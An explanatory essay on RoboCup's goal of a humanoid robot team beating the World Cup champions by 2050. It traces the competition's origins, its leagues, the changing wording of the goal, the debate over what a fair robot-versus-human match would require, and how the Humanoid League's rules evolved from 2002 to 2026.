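# RoboCup's 2050 goal and what it shows about milestones as measures of progress

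## What RoboCup is and why its founders set a fifty-year goal

RoboCup is a yearly international competition in which autonomous robots play football. It also includes a research symposium and contests for robots that do other work. The organisers' long-term aim, known as the 2050 goal, is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the latest World Cup winners by the middle of the 21st century, under the rules of FIFA, football's world governing body. The first tournament took place in 1997, so more than half of the allotted time has gone, and the match is still far off. Whether such a distant goal can show how far a field has come depends largely on what the founders wanted football to do for research in artificial intelligence (AI), and they wanted two different things.

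### Origins, 1992 to 1997

The official history on RoboCup's website credits the idea of football-playing robots to Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, who presented it in 1992. In *On Seeing Robots*, Mackworth (1993) criticised the way researchers then built intelligent robots, with one module to turn camera signals into symbols, another to reason out a plan and a third to carry it out. He listed eight assumptions behind this design, including that the robot knows everything relevant, that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, that there are no other agents in the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. A robot in such a world only needs to look around once, before it starts. Mackworth offered football as an example of a world that breaks all of these assumptions. It has teammates, opponents and a referee, nobody can predict exactly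 where a kicked ball will go, and players run while the ball is in the air.

His laboratory's Dynamo project put this into practice with toy cars. *Can Situated Robots Play Soccer?* (Sahota and Mackworth, 1994) describes two radio-controlled racing cars, each 22 cm long, that played one against one on a field of 244 by 122 cm. A computer used an overhead camera to locate both cars and the ball 60 times a second, to within about a millimetre, and sent driving commands by radio. In a laboratory tournament, the fullest version of the control program played against versions with parts removed, and the scores showed how much the missing parts had contributed.

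Meanwhile a group in Japan had started by asking which large problems AI should take on. Hiroaki Kitano, an AI researcher who later became RoboCup's president, organised a workshop on "grand challenges" in Tokyo in October 1992. Kitano (1993), in *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications*, took the term from a 1991 US law, which defined it as a basic problem in science or engineering that has broad economic and scientific importance and can't be solved without high-performance computers. He complained that AI researchers built clever systems for tiny domains and then could not scale them up. He printed part of the list of candidates from the Tokyo workshop and an American one held earlier that year. It includes speech translation, analysis of the human genome, intelligent vehicles, and programs to beat the grand masters of shogi and go, but not football.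 The omission does not contradict the official history, in which the workshop led to serious discussion of football, but it suggests that football was a less obvious candidate than the others. Football also fitted the 1991 definition poorly.

The Japanese group then studied whether the project was technically and financially feasible and what effect it might have on society. In June 1993 Kitano, Minoru Asada and Yasuo Kuniyoshi decided to launch a competition, which they named the Robot J-League after Japan's new professional football league. Within a month researchers abroad were asking to join, and the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup. In 1995 they announced the first tournament, to be held in 1997, which gave teams two years to build robots and raise money.

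A trial event in Osaka in November 1996 drew eight teams, all playing in simulation. Peter Stone, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and later president of RoboCup, recalled in AIhub's *RoboCup and its role in the history and future of AI* (2021) that his was the only team from outside Japan, and that Mackworth's paper had inspired him to take up the subject. *RoboCup-97* (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reports that the first full RoboCup, in Nagoya, had ten teams with real robots, 29 in simulation and more than 5,000 spectators. Under the rules in the founders' paper, *RoboCup* (Kitano, Asada and colleagues), the smaller class of robots pushed an orange golf ball around a table tennis table, with at most five robots a side and no offside.

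### The leagues and a short chronology

RoboCup divides its football into leagues, each with its own robots and rulebook. The descriptions below mostly follow *Robot Competitions Ideal Benchmarks for Robotics Research* by Behnke (2006), who built humanoid players himself. The note on the NAO robot comes from *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025).

- Simulation League (1997): programs play each other on a virtual pitch.
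- Small Size League (1997): small wheeled robots, with cameras above the field to track them.
- Middle Size League (1997): larger wheeled robots that may use only the sensors they carry.
- Four-Legged League (1999): Sony's Aibo robot dogs, the same model for every team.
- Standard Platform League, successor to the Four-Legged League: every team programs the same small humanoid, the NAO.
- Humanoid League (2002): two-legged robots with a human body plan, many of them the teams' own designs.
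- Humanoid Soccer League (2026): a merger of the Humanoid and Standard Platform leagues.

Outside football, teams compete in disaster rescue, household service and industrial logistics, and children have a junior competition. Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) reported that the football competitions turned mainly to humanoids in 2026. That July in Incheon, South Korea, humanoid teams played eleven against eleven for the first time, and B-Human of Bremen beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

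| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mackworth proposes robot football; Kitano's workshop on grand challenges meets in Tokyo | RoboCup |
| 1993 | Asada, Kuniyoshi and Kitano decide to launch a competition | RoboCup |
| 1996 | Trial event in Osaka | RoboCup |
| 1997 | First RoboCup, in Nagoya | Noda and colleagues |
| 2002 | Humanoid League begins | Behnke |
| 2005 | First two-a-side matches between humanoids | Behnke |
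| 2021 | Fully remote event, after the cancellation of 2020 | AIhub |
| 2026 | First eleven-a-side humanoid match, in Incheon | RoboCup |

### Football as a landmark project

In RoboCup's founding paper, Kitano and colleagues classify ambitious projects by the value of reaching the goal itself. They call a project a grand challenge if reaching its goal would have a large social impact. They concede that a football-playing robot would have no such impact, so they call RoboCup a "landmark project", meaning one whose goal has little direct use but whose pursuit should produce useful technology.

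RoboCup's founders took the Apollo programme as their model. They argue that landing a man on the moon brought little direct economic return, but that the technology and trained people it produced became a foundation for American industry. From this they draw three conditions for a good landmark. It must appeal to a wide public, it must be impossible to reach without a series of technical breakthroughs, and it must require technologies that later industries can build on.

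Researchers can't plan their daily work from a distant goal alone, so the scheme also needs intermediate steps, as Apollo had in the Mercury and Gemini flights. RoboCup's first subgoal was to build robot and software teams that play "reasonably well with modified rules", and the founders expected even this to yield technology that industry could use. In 1997 they estimated that the final goal, then a victory over Brazil, was decades away "if not centuries". The fifty-year horizon appears in RoboCup's *Objective*, the statement of aims on its website, which cites as precedents the time from the Wright brothers to Apollo (in fact 66 years) and the time from the first digital computers to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

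Some AI researchers preferred nearer goals. *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), from a panel at the field's main American conference, called for concrete problems with a good chance of being solved within five to ten years. A panel that sets such goals can find out within a career whether it chose well. RoboCup's founders gave up that chance in return for a goal that would last for decades.

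The founders assert Apollo's industrial benefits without measuring them. They also chose what they call the most successful example of a landmark project, so we can infer little from it about how such projects usually turn out. Apollo had government money, while university groups make up most of RoboCup. The evidence for RoboCup's own by-products is suggestive at best. *Simulation leagues* (2014) reports that a search for RoboCup's name in a major literature database gave over 25,000 results, but that figure measures attention, not useful technology. In *An Overview of RoboCup-2002 Fukuoka/Busan*, Asada, Obst and colleagues (2003) wrote only that the new humanoid league "could generate major spillover effects".

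### Football as a standard problem

The founders also wanted football to serve as a standard problem, a shared task on which researchers can compare different methods. Chess had been the best-known standard problem in AI, and programmers had tested search algorithms on it for decades. Kitano and colleagues attributed its success largely to clear measurement, since a program's playing strength can be expressed as a rating computed from its results against other rated players. By 1997 little challenge remained in chess. The founders wanted a successor that would exercise different abilities, and they listed the differences between chess and football in a five-row table.

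| | Chess | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Static | Dynamic |
| State change | Turn taking | Real time |
| Access to information | Complete | Incomplete |
| Sensor readings | Symbolic | Non-symbolic |
| Control | Central | Distributed |

A chess position stays the same while the program computes its move, but in football the ball keeps moving, so a decision that comes a second late can be wrong. A chess program also has the whole board available, while a robot's camera shows only part of the pitch and other robots often block its view. The program receives the position as exact symbols (a knight on f3), whereas the robot has to work out from pixels which white blob is the ball. And one program moves all sixteen pieces on its side, but each robot footballer has to decide for itself, without being sure that its teammates have interpreted the situation the same way. Mackworth had used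 much the same features to argue against the classical robot designs, though he and the Japanese group came to football separately.

The table describes football as people play it, which the early leagues reproduced to varying degrees. In Small Size, cameras above the field could see everything at once. Simulated players had no raw images to interpret, and their control was distributed only because the rules required separate logic for each player and let programs communicate only through the match server. Of the original leagues, only Middle Size, which bars external sensors, came close to matching all five rows. Splitting up the problem was a sensible way to start, but a win in one league was evidence about only some of the five features.

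### Where the two roles pull apart

The organisers must make the task harder as the teams improve, because a landmark has to stay out of reach. But if a standard problem changes, results from different years no longer measure the same thing. This conflict didn't arise in chess, where the rules stayed the same as programs improved and a rating meant roughly the same thing from one decade to the next.

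RoboCup's rules began changing before the first match. The founders started drafting them in 1993 and made two major changes between first announcing them in 1995 and the summer of 1997. Kitano and colleagues promised more changes, "reflecting progress of research of participants". Under RoboCup's current statement of aims, a technical committee for each league reviews the rules every year to bring the game closer to the real world. Behnke, who wrote the Humanoid League's rules for 2006, argued that rules must develop "to keep the challenges challenging", but not become so hard that the challenge is hopeless and attracts no participants. That is reasonable advice for running a competition, but it means the competition cannot be a fixed test.

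Results can still be compared within a single year. All teams play under the same rules in the same hall, on a date they did not choose, which is a much stricter test than a video from a team's own laboratory. Behnke points out that Team Osaka was named best humanoid team three times in a row, up to 2006, despite the luck involved in football, so the contest was evidently measuring something real about the teams. But the titles show only that Osaka stayed ahead of its rivals, not how much the whole league improved. Goals scored have the same weakness, because the opponents also change every year.

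A landmark needs public appeal, but that appeal can also cause problems. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) takes the Small Size League as its example. Teams there relied on fast omnidirectional drives, devices that kicked the ball across the field at high speed, and rotating bars that kept the ball attached to the robot. The kickers and bars have no equivalent in human football, but they were easier to develop than good AI and made matches exciting. The teams that had invested in them also had a say in the rules. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng are not neutral, since they helped to run events for a rival organisation, FIRA, and the paper also argues for their own format. Still, their point about incentives applies to any contest whose competitors help to write its rules. They also grant that RoboCup made better use of football as a challenge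 than FIRA did, because it organised its competitions around the 2050 goal.

Sahota and Mackworth's small tournament used football only as a standard problem. The field and rules stayed the same, earlier and simpler versions of the program served as opponents, and the experimenters could repeat games until luck averaged out. They could therefore measure exactly how much an improvement helped, but only for two toy cars, and the games would not have drawn a crowd of 5,000. RoboCup's founders wanted both the crowd and the measurement. They exempted only the rules of the final match, which are FIFA's, from yearly revision.

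## What the 2050 goal says and what it leaves undecided

Within about five years, the founders changed the opponent in the final match, added a deadline and narrowed the kind of robot. In 2024, RoboCup researchers were still debating what would make a victory count.

### From Brazil to the latest World Cup winner

The target in 1997 was Brazil, which had won the men's World Cup in 1994. In the founding paper, Kitano and colleagues guessed that reaching the goal would take decades or even centuries, but they set no deadline. Their statement of the goal mentions neither FIFA's rules nor a human-like body. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the humanoid players they eventually wanted, which would run, kick and pass with their feet, throw the ball with their hands and head it. They thought a whole team of humanoids was impossible with the technology of the time, so they offered humanoids only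 a demonstration track.

*The Robot World Cup Initiative*, an early RoboCup web page that the organisers were still updating in spring 1998, also introduces the project without a deadline. It lists a humanoid league as a possible addition, alongside a track for remotely operated robots. The later wording of the goal admits only fully autonomous players, which would exclude a remote-control track.

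Kitano and Asada took up humanoids in *RoboCup Humanoid Challenge* (1998). They later promoted a humanoid team that would beat the world champions by 2050 as the "millennium challenge" for robotics. *The road to RoboCup 2050* (Burkhard and colleagues, 2002) stated the goal with all the conditions that RoboCup uses today. In Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002), Kitano described the goal more loosely, as a team of robots able to beat the human champions by 2050, and left out the humanoid body and the rules.

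| Version | Opponent | Deadline | Players | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano and colleagues, 1997 | Brazil's World Cup team | None | Robots | Not stated |
| Burkhard and colleagues, 2002 | Latest World Cup winner | Mid-21st century | Fully autonomous humanoids | FIFA's |
| Kitano in Scientific American, 2002 | World Cup champions | 2050 | Robots | Not stated |
| RoboCup's current page | Latest World Cup winner | Middle of the 21st century | Fully autonomous humanoids | FIFA's |

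Later accounts tend to date the finished wording of the goal too early. An article in Smithsonian Magazine presents it as the stated objective of the 1997 event in Nagoya. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *RoboCup: Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, the report of an October 2003 meeting of RoboCup's executive committee, that the organisers had stated the 2050 goal in 1996. The founding paper is evidence against both accounts. It mentions Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, so Kitano and colleagues were still working on the text after May 1997, yet it gives no target date. Some of them may have talked about 2050 before then, but the published wording did not include the date until later.

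RoboCup's current page keeps most of the 1997 text, but it replaces "Brazil" with "the human world champion team" and drops the mention of centuries, leaving "decades of effort". The organisers added the sentence with the 2050 deadline above this passage, so the page now states the ultimate goal twice, and only the first statement has a deadline and conditions.

### Where the date came from

RoboCup cites two precedents for its fifty-year span. One, from the digital computer to Deep Blue, fits well. ENIAC, the American machine that people often take as the starting point, began work at the end of 1945, a little over 51 years before Deep Blue's victory. The other, from the Wright brothers to Apollo, is a poor fit because it took 66 years, and nobody had launched a satellite fifty years after the first flight. If the robots took as long as either precedent, counting from 1997, they would win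 in about 2048 or 2063.

The choice of starting point matters more than the arithmetic. Both precedents are timed from a working machine, but RoboCup is timed from the announcement of a goal. Waseda University in Tokyo built a walking humanoid in 1973, and fifty years from then ended in 2023. Apollo took only eight years from its announcement, in Kennedy's speech to Congress in May 1961, to the landing in July 1969.

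The analogy does support the weaker claim that engineers have sometimes gone from a crude first machine to an apparently absurd feat within one lifetime. It can't show that football is such a case, because the founders picked two precedents that had already succeeded. By contrast, physicists began trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion in the 1950s and still have no power station. Veloso's description of the goal is more modest and easier to defend. She wrote that the organisers stated it "not as an exact scientific goal, but as an audacious challenge".

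The deadline, "the middle of the 21st century", could mean 2050 or a few years either side, though people in RoboCup usually say 2050. If FIFA keeps its four-year cycle, there will be a men's World Cup in 2050, so a match that year would be against the winners of either 2046 or 2050, depending on the month.

### The clauses of the goal

The goal requires the robots to be **fully autonomous**. This excludes remote control, but a team would still be autonomous if a single program ran all eleven robots without human help. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, ask whether that would still be football. The requirement also doesn't cover other kinds of help. At the time of the paper, human-sized robots were so unstable that a handler had to walk behind them to catch them. Human players get treatment on the pitch when hurt, and nobody has decided what the equivalent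 would be for a robot with a broken knee joint.

The word "humanoid" doesn't fix a height, a weight, a top speed or a number of joints. The founders did not need legs to win. In 2002 the wheeled robots could already react to a moving ball, while the first humanoids walked so slowly that Scientific American asked why anyone would bother with legs. Masato Hirose, who led the development of Honda's Asimo, answered that a humanoid can go wherever a person can, including up stairs. This is a reason to want humanoids in houses, and it fits the founders' hope for useful by-products. Core77's *Robocup 2007 The Finals Day One* (2007), a spectator's account of the Small Size matches, describes "fully-autonomous" and "humanoid" as outdated qualifications that held back an otherwise impressive game. The writer was right that requiring humanoids accounts for much of the difficulty, but underrated what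 the puck-shaped robots would have lacked on a real pitch, starting with their overhead cameras.

FIFA's rules set the size of the pitch, the number of players and the length of the match. They were never meant to define a player, so they put no limits on a player's size, shape or motors. Some of them also fit robots badly. For example, football's Laws of the Game forbid players to wear or use electronic communication equipment. A strict referee could apply that ban to the robots' radio links, or even to the robots themselves.

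RoboCup's leagues have always adapted these laws. In its Middle Size rulebook, RoboCup (2010) printed FIFA's text with its own changes beside it, and gave the changes precedence wherever the two conflicted. In the final match, FIFA's laws would take precedence instead. The robots would have to comply with the laws in force by then, which may differ from today's. Football's lawmakers have already raised the number of substitutes a team may use from three to five, for example.

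The opponent is the winner of the most recent World Cup, so the robots would play the best human team of the day, and the goal no longer depends on Brazil staying good. The goal doesn't specify the men's tournament, though the founders' choice of Brazil in 1997 suggests they had it in mind. The winners also have to agree to play.

**A game.** One victory is enough, and RoboCup doesn't limit the number of attempts. This makes the goal easier than it looks, because football matches have few goals and the weaker team often wins. Suppose that the robots average half a goal a match against the champions and the champions average two, and that goals arrive independently at random, a common simple model of football scores. The robots' chance of winning is the sum, over every possible score *k*, of the chance that the champions score exactly *k* times the chance that the robots score more than *k*:

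P(robots win) = Σ P(champions score *k*) × P(robots score more than *k*) ≈ 0.08

A team that scores a quarter as often as its opponent would therefore win about one match in twelve. If it played the champions once a year for ten years, it would have a 57% chance of winning at least once. The same problem arose in chess. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match 4–2, and the chess world dates its victory to the six-game rematch of 1997.

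### What would count as playing football

Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) took up the missing conditions in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, a chapter in a book on football and philosophy. They hoped their robots would one day play football against humans, and they asked what is essential to the game. Rossi and colleagues, including Stone, revise and extend the argument in the 2024 paper.

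They start with two machines that would satisfy FIFA's rules. One is a goalkeeper the size and shape of the goal, which no shot could pass. The other loads the ball into a cannon and fires it into the corner of the net. A team with both would be very hard to beat, but "nobody would be particularly impressed". Chess and Go never raised this problem, because they test only the choice of moves. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could choose moves by any means, and winning still showed that they were better at the game. In football a machine can win through its body alone, so a victory would show that robots are better than people at football only if their bodies were comparable.

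According to Rossi and colleagues, the 2010 chapter proposed limits on:

- **Ability:** no robot may be so fast, strong or precise that it no longer counts as human-like.
- **Team composition:** the players must differ from one another somewhat in what they can do.
- **Communication:** teammates may communicate only through sounds that humans can perceive.
- **Coaching:** a robot coach must be on a similar footing to a human one.

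Without the rule on team composition, a team could field eleven identical robots that each run as fast, shoot as hard and pass as well as the best humans at those skills. Every robot would be within the human range, as the rule on ability requires, but no human team has eleven players like that.

Rossi and colleagues repeat the limits without putting numbers on them, and some of their ideas show how hard the limits would be to word. Caleb Rascon, a co-author, suggests that the robots could replace their radio network with sounds in the human hearing range, which need not be speech. That would satisfy the limit on communication, but the human players could not interpret the sounds. Rascon also suggests that robots could listen to their opponents for a deep breath before a sprint or a small sigh after a failed move. Human players can hear these things too, but they can't pay attention to all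 of them at once, and limiting the type of signal would not limit how much information a robot gets from it.

Safety makes the conditions harder still, and the goal doesn't mention it. Rossi and colleagues give an example from the Middle Size League, where a robot may weigh 40 kg and can drive at 4 metres a second. If it hits a person and stops within a hundredth of a second, the force is about 16 kilonewtons, some forty times the robot's weight. Nobody would agree to play against robots that ignored this danger. But if the robots always pull out of a challenge, human players will learn to run straight at them, much as human drivers have become more reckless around self-driving cars. Rossi and colleagues propose that each robot weigh the risk of an injury against the value of the ball, and that the humans accept some risk, but they concede that the conflict may have no full solution.

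The people building the robots have mostly not worked on these questions yet. Rossi and colleagues cite a survey in which students and researchers active in RoboCup ranked twelve research areas by their importance for playing humans in 2050. Locomotion came first, safety fifth, human-robot interaction ninth and natural language understanding last. This order made sense while robots still fell over, but it left few people working on the terms of the match.

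### Who sets the limits

One objection is that builders who choose the restrictions can choose the result. They could set the speed limit at the top of the human range, leave accuracy unrestricted and win on passing. The people proposing limits are not neutral, since a vice president of RoboCup's federation and members of competing teams co-wrote the 2024 paper with Stone.

Without any limits on the robots, though, a win would probably show little beyond their physical superiority. Itsuki Noda, a co-author of the founding paper, told Vice that it "won't be so hard for robots to beat humans", since engineers will be able to build a very powerful kicking machine and a goalkeeper faster than the ball. He thinks the hard part is making a robot that never injures people and can understand their intentions.

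RoboCup's Middle Size League already has a limit of this kind. Eindhoven University of Technology's *The Messi of robot soccer is a tricycle with a fisheye* explains that the league caps a robot's base at 52 by 52 cm and its height at 80 cm because a robot could easily be made large enough to fill the goal. RoboCup's *Middle Size Robot League* (2016) gives the organisers' principle that rules should avoid constraining a robot's design unless this seems necessary.

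This experience doesn't answer the objection, however. When two robot teams play each other, a size limit applies to both, so the rule-makers gain little by setting it higher or lower. In a match against humans, limits on size and speed would bind only the robots, and raising or lowering them would change the odds.

The builders could limit their discretion by tying the limits to measurements of people. For example, they could cap a robot's speed at the fastest sprint of the previous World Cup and commit to that figure years before any robot comes near it. The human champions could also refuse terms they thought unfair, though a large enough fee might change their minds. The objection is therefore a good reason to fix the limits early and let outsiders help write them, but not to drop them.

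Some philosophers of sport have a doubt that no list of limits would remove. *Will robots ever play sports?* (2016) applies an argument from the philosophy of mind, that a robot may seem to be doing something without actually doing it. On this view, a robot team could win under every limit without having played. RoboCup can reasonably leave that question alone, because its goal requires only a win, which a referee can confirm without knowing what goes on inside the players.

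The official sentence has hardly changed during this discussion. The version in The Kurzweil Library's *The evolution of robot soccer* (2012) matches the one from 2002, and today's differs from both only in small points of grammar. RoboCup's page also still includes the 1997 paper's "more modest goal" of a robot team that plays like human players. The proposed limits would change that goal's role, because a victory over humans would count only if the robots played roughly like them. The question of wireless communication has also stayed open. At the 2003 meeting Hans-Dieter Burkhard, the main author of the 2002 article, asked whether it would be fair for the robots to use it, or whether the humans should then be allowed technical equipment of their own. In 2024 Rossi and colleagues proposed an exercise in which the organisers would switch off the robots' radios and make them rely on sound.

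## How the yearly rulebook raises the difficulty

The conditions for the 2050 match have stayed vague, but the robots play every summer and need exact rules. The Humanoid League's rulebooks are more useful to follow than the other leagues' because its robots have humanlike bodies, as the 2050 goal requires, and because its website still has the editions back to 2002.

### From technical challenge to match rule

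RoboCup expects each league's technical committee to discuss new rules with participants and other researchers, using a roadmap for the next five to ten years as a reference. According to the Humanoid League's website, its teams elect part of the committee, and team leaders comment and vote at a yearly meeting during the tournament.

Team leaders discussed and voted on changes for the 2015 rules at the 2014 tournament in João Pessoa, Brazil. The committee then released a draft with every change marked, and the RoboCup Humanoid League asked the teams for comments. The draft announced artificial grass, white goals and a mostly white ball, but left the technical challenges for later. The final version came out on 29 June 2015, shortly before the tournament in Hefei, China.

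A technical challenge is a side contest in one skill. According to Baltes, Sadeghnejad and colleagues in *RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives* (2014), these contests are meant to encourage skills that robots can't yet use in matches. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Rules and Setup* (2015) gave each team 25 minutes to attempt four tasks, in any order and as often as it liked. The best team in a task earned 10 points, the next two earned 7 and 5, and every other team that succeeded earned 3. Winning the football tournament was worth 60 points, so the side contests could supply up to 40 of a possible 100. Teams had to enter the robots they used in matches, with no hardware changes, so they couldn't bring one built only for jumping.

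In early matches, the ball had a known, bright colour. The RoboCup Humanoid League's *The Rules & Setup for Osaka 2005* (2005) allowed a pink or an orange ball, and the referee tossed a coin if the two teams couldn't agree on one. This made the ball easy to find, because the software could label each pixel of the camera image by colour and take a round orange patch to be the ball. The league later added a technical challenge in which robots had to play with an arbitrary ball. Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015) report in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* that this skill became part of regular matches in 2015.

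The match rule was narrower than the challenge. The ball had to be at least half white, and the smallest robots used FIFA's size 1, about 13 cm across. But the goals also became white that year, so the ball, goalposts and lines had similar colours. *A Monocular Vision System for Playing Soccer* (2018) reports that simple colour methods stopped working after these changes, and that lines painted on artificial grass no longer looked properly white. Software now had to recognise the ball by its shape and texture. By 2024 the committee had dropped the colour requirement. *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game 2023/2024* (2024) specifies a spherical ball of the right size that looks and moves like a leather one.

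Gerndt and colleagues don't report how many teams had mastered the challenge before 2015, and the rulebook's appendix on future changes sets no pass mark. The committee decides when a skill is ready for matches, based on its own judgement and that of the team leaders rather than a measured success rate. This lets the committee react to what it sees at the tournament.

Some skills take much longer to move from the technical challenges into matches. In 2005 the challenge included a walk across a bed of hexagonal tiles between 9 and 24 mm high. Matches stayed on flat ground for another ten years, until the committee replaced the carpet with artificial grass about 30 mm long. Other skills, such as recovering from a push, kicking a moving ball and kicking the ball high, were technical challenges in 2015 and still were in 2024. The high kick became harder in 2015, when the small robots had to lift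 a larger, heavier ball.

The committee can also reward a skill during the match without requiring it. Under the 2006 rules, robots that could walk to their places before kick-off chose their own positions, while robots that people had to carry started from fixed marks. The merged league of 2026 does something similar with the referee's whistle. According to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026), the computer that runs the match sends the radio signal to start play with a ten-second delay, so a robot that recognises the whistle can start moving up to ten seconds before one that waits for the radio. In 2015 Gerndt and colleagues still listed recognising the whistle as an unsolved problem, since a referee on the next pitch might be standing closer to the robot than its own referee.

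### Penalty kicks to team play, 2002 to 2013

About a dozen teams came to the first Humanoid League competition, in Fukuoka in 2002, with robots between 20 and 180 cm tall. Some robots drew their power through a cable, some relied on a computer beside the field, and some could not act on their own. Matches were not possible, so the committee held a one-leg balancing event, penalty kicks, and a free demonstration marked by a panel of judges. To let such different robots compete, it adjusted the scores so that a goal by a remotely controlled robot counted half as much as one by an autonomous robot. Robots that teams had bought ready-made received a smaller handicap.

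By 2004 every robot acted autonomously and did all its computing on board. Baltes and colleagues write that the committee therefore removed the score adjustments, although the 2005 rulebook still included an adjustment for bought robots. A walking race around a pole replaced balancing on one leg, and the main tournament became a penalty shoot-out. The committee later dropped the free demonstration, because teams preferred goals and other measurable results to judges' marks.

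After demonstrations in 2003 and 2004, two-against-two matches became the main event in 2005 for KidSize, the smallest class, whose robots were then under 60 cm tall. Each match had two eight-minute halves. The committee increased teams to three players in 2008, by which time most teams' robots could walk reliably on a flat floor. Larger robots followed more slowly. Those between 100 and 120 cm tall began playing two a side in 2010, but the largest were too fragile to survive a fall, and some weighed more than 40 kg and could have hurt someone.

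As walking became routine, seeing became the hard part of the game, and the committee raised the difficulty by removing aids to vision. *RoboCupSoccer Humanoid League Rules and Setup* (Behnke, 2006) describes the earlier aids. One goal was yellow inside and the other blue. A pole with three coloured bands stood at each corner, and a robot could tell from the order of the bands which end of the field it was looking at. Lamps lit the field at between 600 and 1,200 lux, varying by no more than 300 lux from place to place.

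The committee first removed the corner poles, then the poles along the side lines. In 2010 it stopped using special lighting, so the brightness depended on the hall. It removed the coloured back walls of the goals, leaving only the coloured posts, and in 2013 it made both goals yellow. The field was now symmetrical, so a robot saw the same things from corresponding places in each half and had to keep track of which way it was facing. If it lost track after a fall, it might attack its own goal.

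Teams could adapt to each of these steps by writing better software, without a new machine. Approaches that relied on the old markers stopped working.

### The trustees' challenge of 2013

At the end of the 2013 tournament, RoboCup's board of trustees issued a challenge to all the leagues. Baltes and colleagues report that the trustees saw only "incremental improvements rather than radical breakthroughs". Gerndt and colleagues describe the complaint as a failure to aim consistently for the 2050 goal. A league could have one problem without the other, since teams can make quick progress at a game that doesn't lead towards the 2050 goal. The University of Bonn lists a panel on incremental progress and radical changes at that year's humanoid football workshop.

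After talking to the team leaders, the Humanoid League's committee responded by pushing for larger robots. For 2014 it raised the KidSize height limit from 60 to 90 cm. The field grew from 24 to 54 square metres (6 by 9 m), the goals and ball got larger, and each team could field four players instead of three. The committee also let the size classes overlap, so a team could enter an 85 cm robot in KidSize one year and in the next class up the following year.

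The new height limit permitted larger robots without requiring them. The minimum height was 40 cm in 2015 and still 40 cm in 2024, though the committee had spoken of raising it in stages to 140 cm. The larger field put more pressure on teams to build larger robots, since a short robot now had much further to walk. Gerndt and colleagues say that many KidSize teams started to experiment with larger robots.

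Cost was a problem from the start. A larger robot needs stronger and much more expensive motors, and it has to travel as cargo because it doesn't fit in checked luggage. Baltes and colleagues named three long-standing teams, from Taiwan and Berlin, that would miss the 2014 tournament for financial reasons. They added that the two larger classes had never attracted more than four to six teams each, and that the plans gave new teams no obvious way in. The committee considered making the best KidSize teams move up a class after two years, and pairing newcomers with experienced teams. Baltes and his co-authors supported the change, and four of them sat on the committee or had written earlier rules, so their warnings carry more weight than their praise for the league's progress.

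The trustees also seem to have disrupted the league's timetable. The appendix to the 2015 rulebook describes a two-year cycle, with major changes one year and small ones the next. But the committee changed the goals in 2013, the robots, field and team size in 2014, and the surface and ball in 2015.

### Football's own laws, and the merger of 2026

Until the mid-2010s, the RoboCup Humanoid League wrote its own rules and modelled them on football's. Its *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game* (2017) instead starts from FIFA's text and adds amendments. The 2020 edition, *Laws of the Game*, marks the departures with notes such as "replaces" and "suspended". For example, it replaces FIFA's sentence allowing natural or artificial surfaces with one that allows only artificial grass. The offside law was still suspended in 2024. This format makes it much easier to see how far the robots'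 game is from the one in the 2050 goal, since anyone can list the exceptions.

By 2024 the league had reduced its size classes from three to two. KidSize robots, now up to 100 cm tall, played four a side, and AdultSize robots, from 100 to 200 cm, played two a side on a field of 14 by 9 m. The lighting could resemble daylight. Every robot in the physical competition needed an emergency stop button.

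The Humanoid Soccer League, which took over in 2026, has three divisions. Its *Newsletter #2* sets their maximum robot heights and weights at 110 cm and 15 kg, 125 cm and 25 kg, and 190 cm and 80 kg. Each division has a Foundation format with fewer players and an Advanced format with more. Mellmann (2026) released the first preliminary version of the full rules, *RoboCup 2026 HSL Rules*, on 11 February, less than five months before the tournament. The table compares the rules for the smallest class of robots across four rulebooks.

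| Year | Players a side | Field | Tallest robot allowed | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 4.5 × 3 m | 60 cm | Orange, 8.4 cm |
| 2015 | 4 | 9 × 6 m | 90 cm | At least half white, about 13 cm |
| 2024 | 4 | 9 × 6 m | 100 cm | FIFA size 1, no colour specified |
| 2026 | Up to 4 or up to 7 | 9 × 6 m | 110 cm | FIFA mini ball or the softer Standard Platform League ball |

The merged rules were a compromise, so the same rule could be harder for some teams and easier for others. In 2026, for example, a team may send up to 12,000 radio messages of at most 512 bytes each in a match, which over twenty minutes comes to about 41 kilobits a second for the whole team. This was a drastic cut for teams from the Humanoid League, whose 2024 rules had allowed each robot one megabit a second. But B-Human, which came from the Standard Platform League, describes the new budget as higher than before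 and changed its robots to send messages at regular intervals.

### Rules that went backwards

The league has always said it wants to reduce its deviations from football's laws. Dropping free kicks, which were in the rules from 2004 to 2007, is the clearest case where it increased them. Under the 2005 rulebook, if a robot fell and couldn't get up within 30 seconds, the referee stopped the game, people stood all the robots up, and the other team took a free kick from where the ball had been. Because robots fell often, these stoppages took up much of a sixteen-minute match. The committee replaced free kicks with a 30-second removal from the field, as in ice hockey, while play continued. Baltes and colleagues write that this made the games much more entertaining.

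They also expected free kicks to return once the robots were good enough. The committee left free kicks out from 2008 until at least 2015, when the rulebook still had a section on them with a notice that removal penalties replaced them. By 2024 referees were again restarting play with free kicks. In 2026 the kick also tested teamwork, because the player who took it could not touch the ball again until another player had. B-Human discouraged its kicker from going after the ball for a few seconds so that a teammate would take over.

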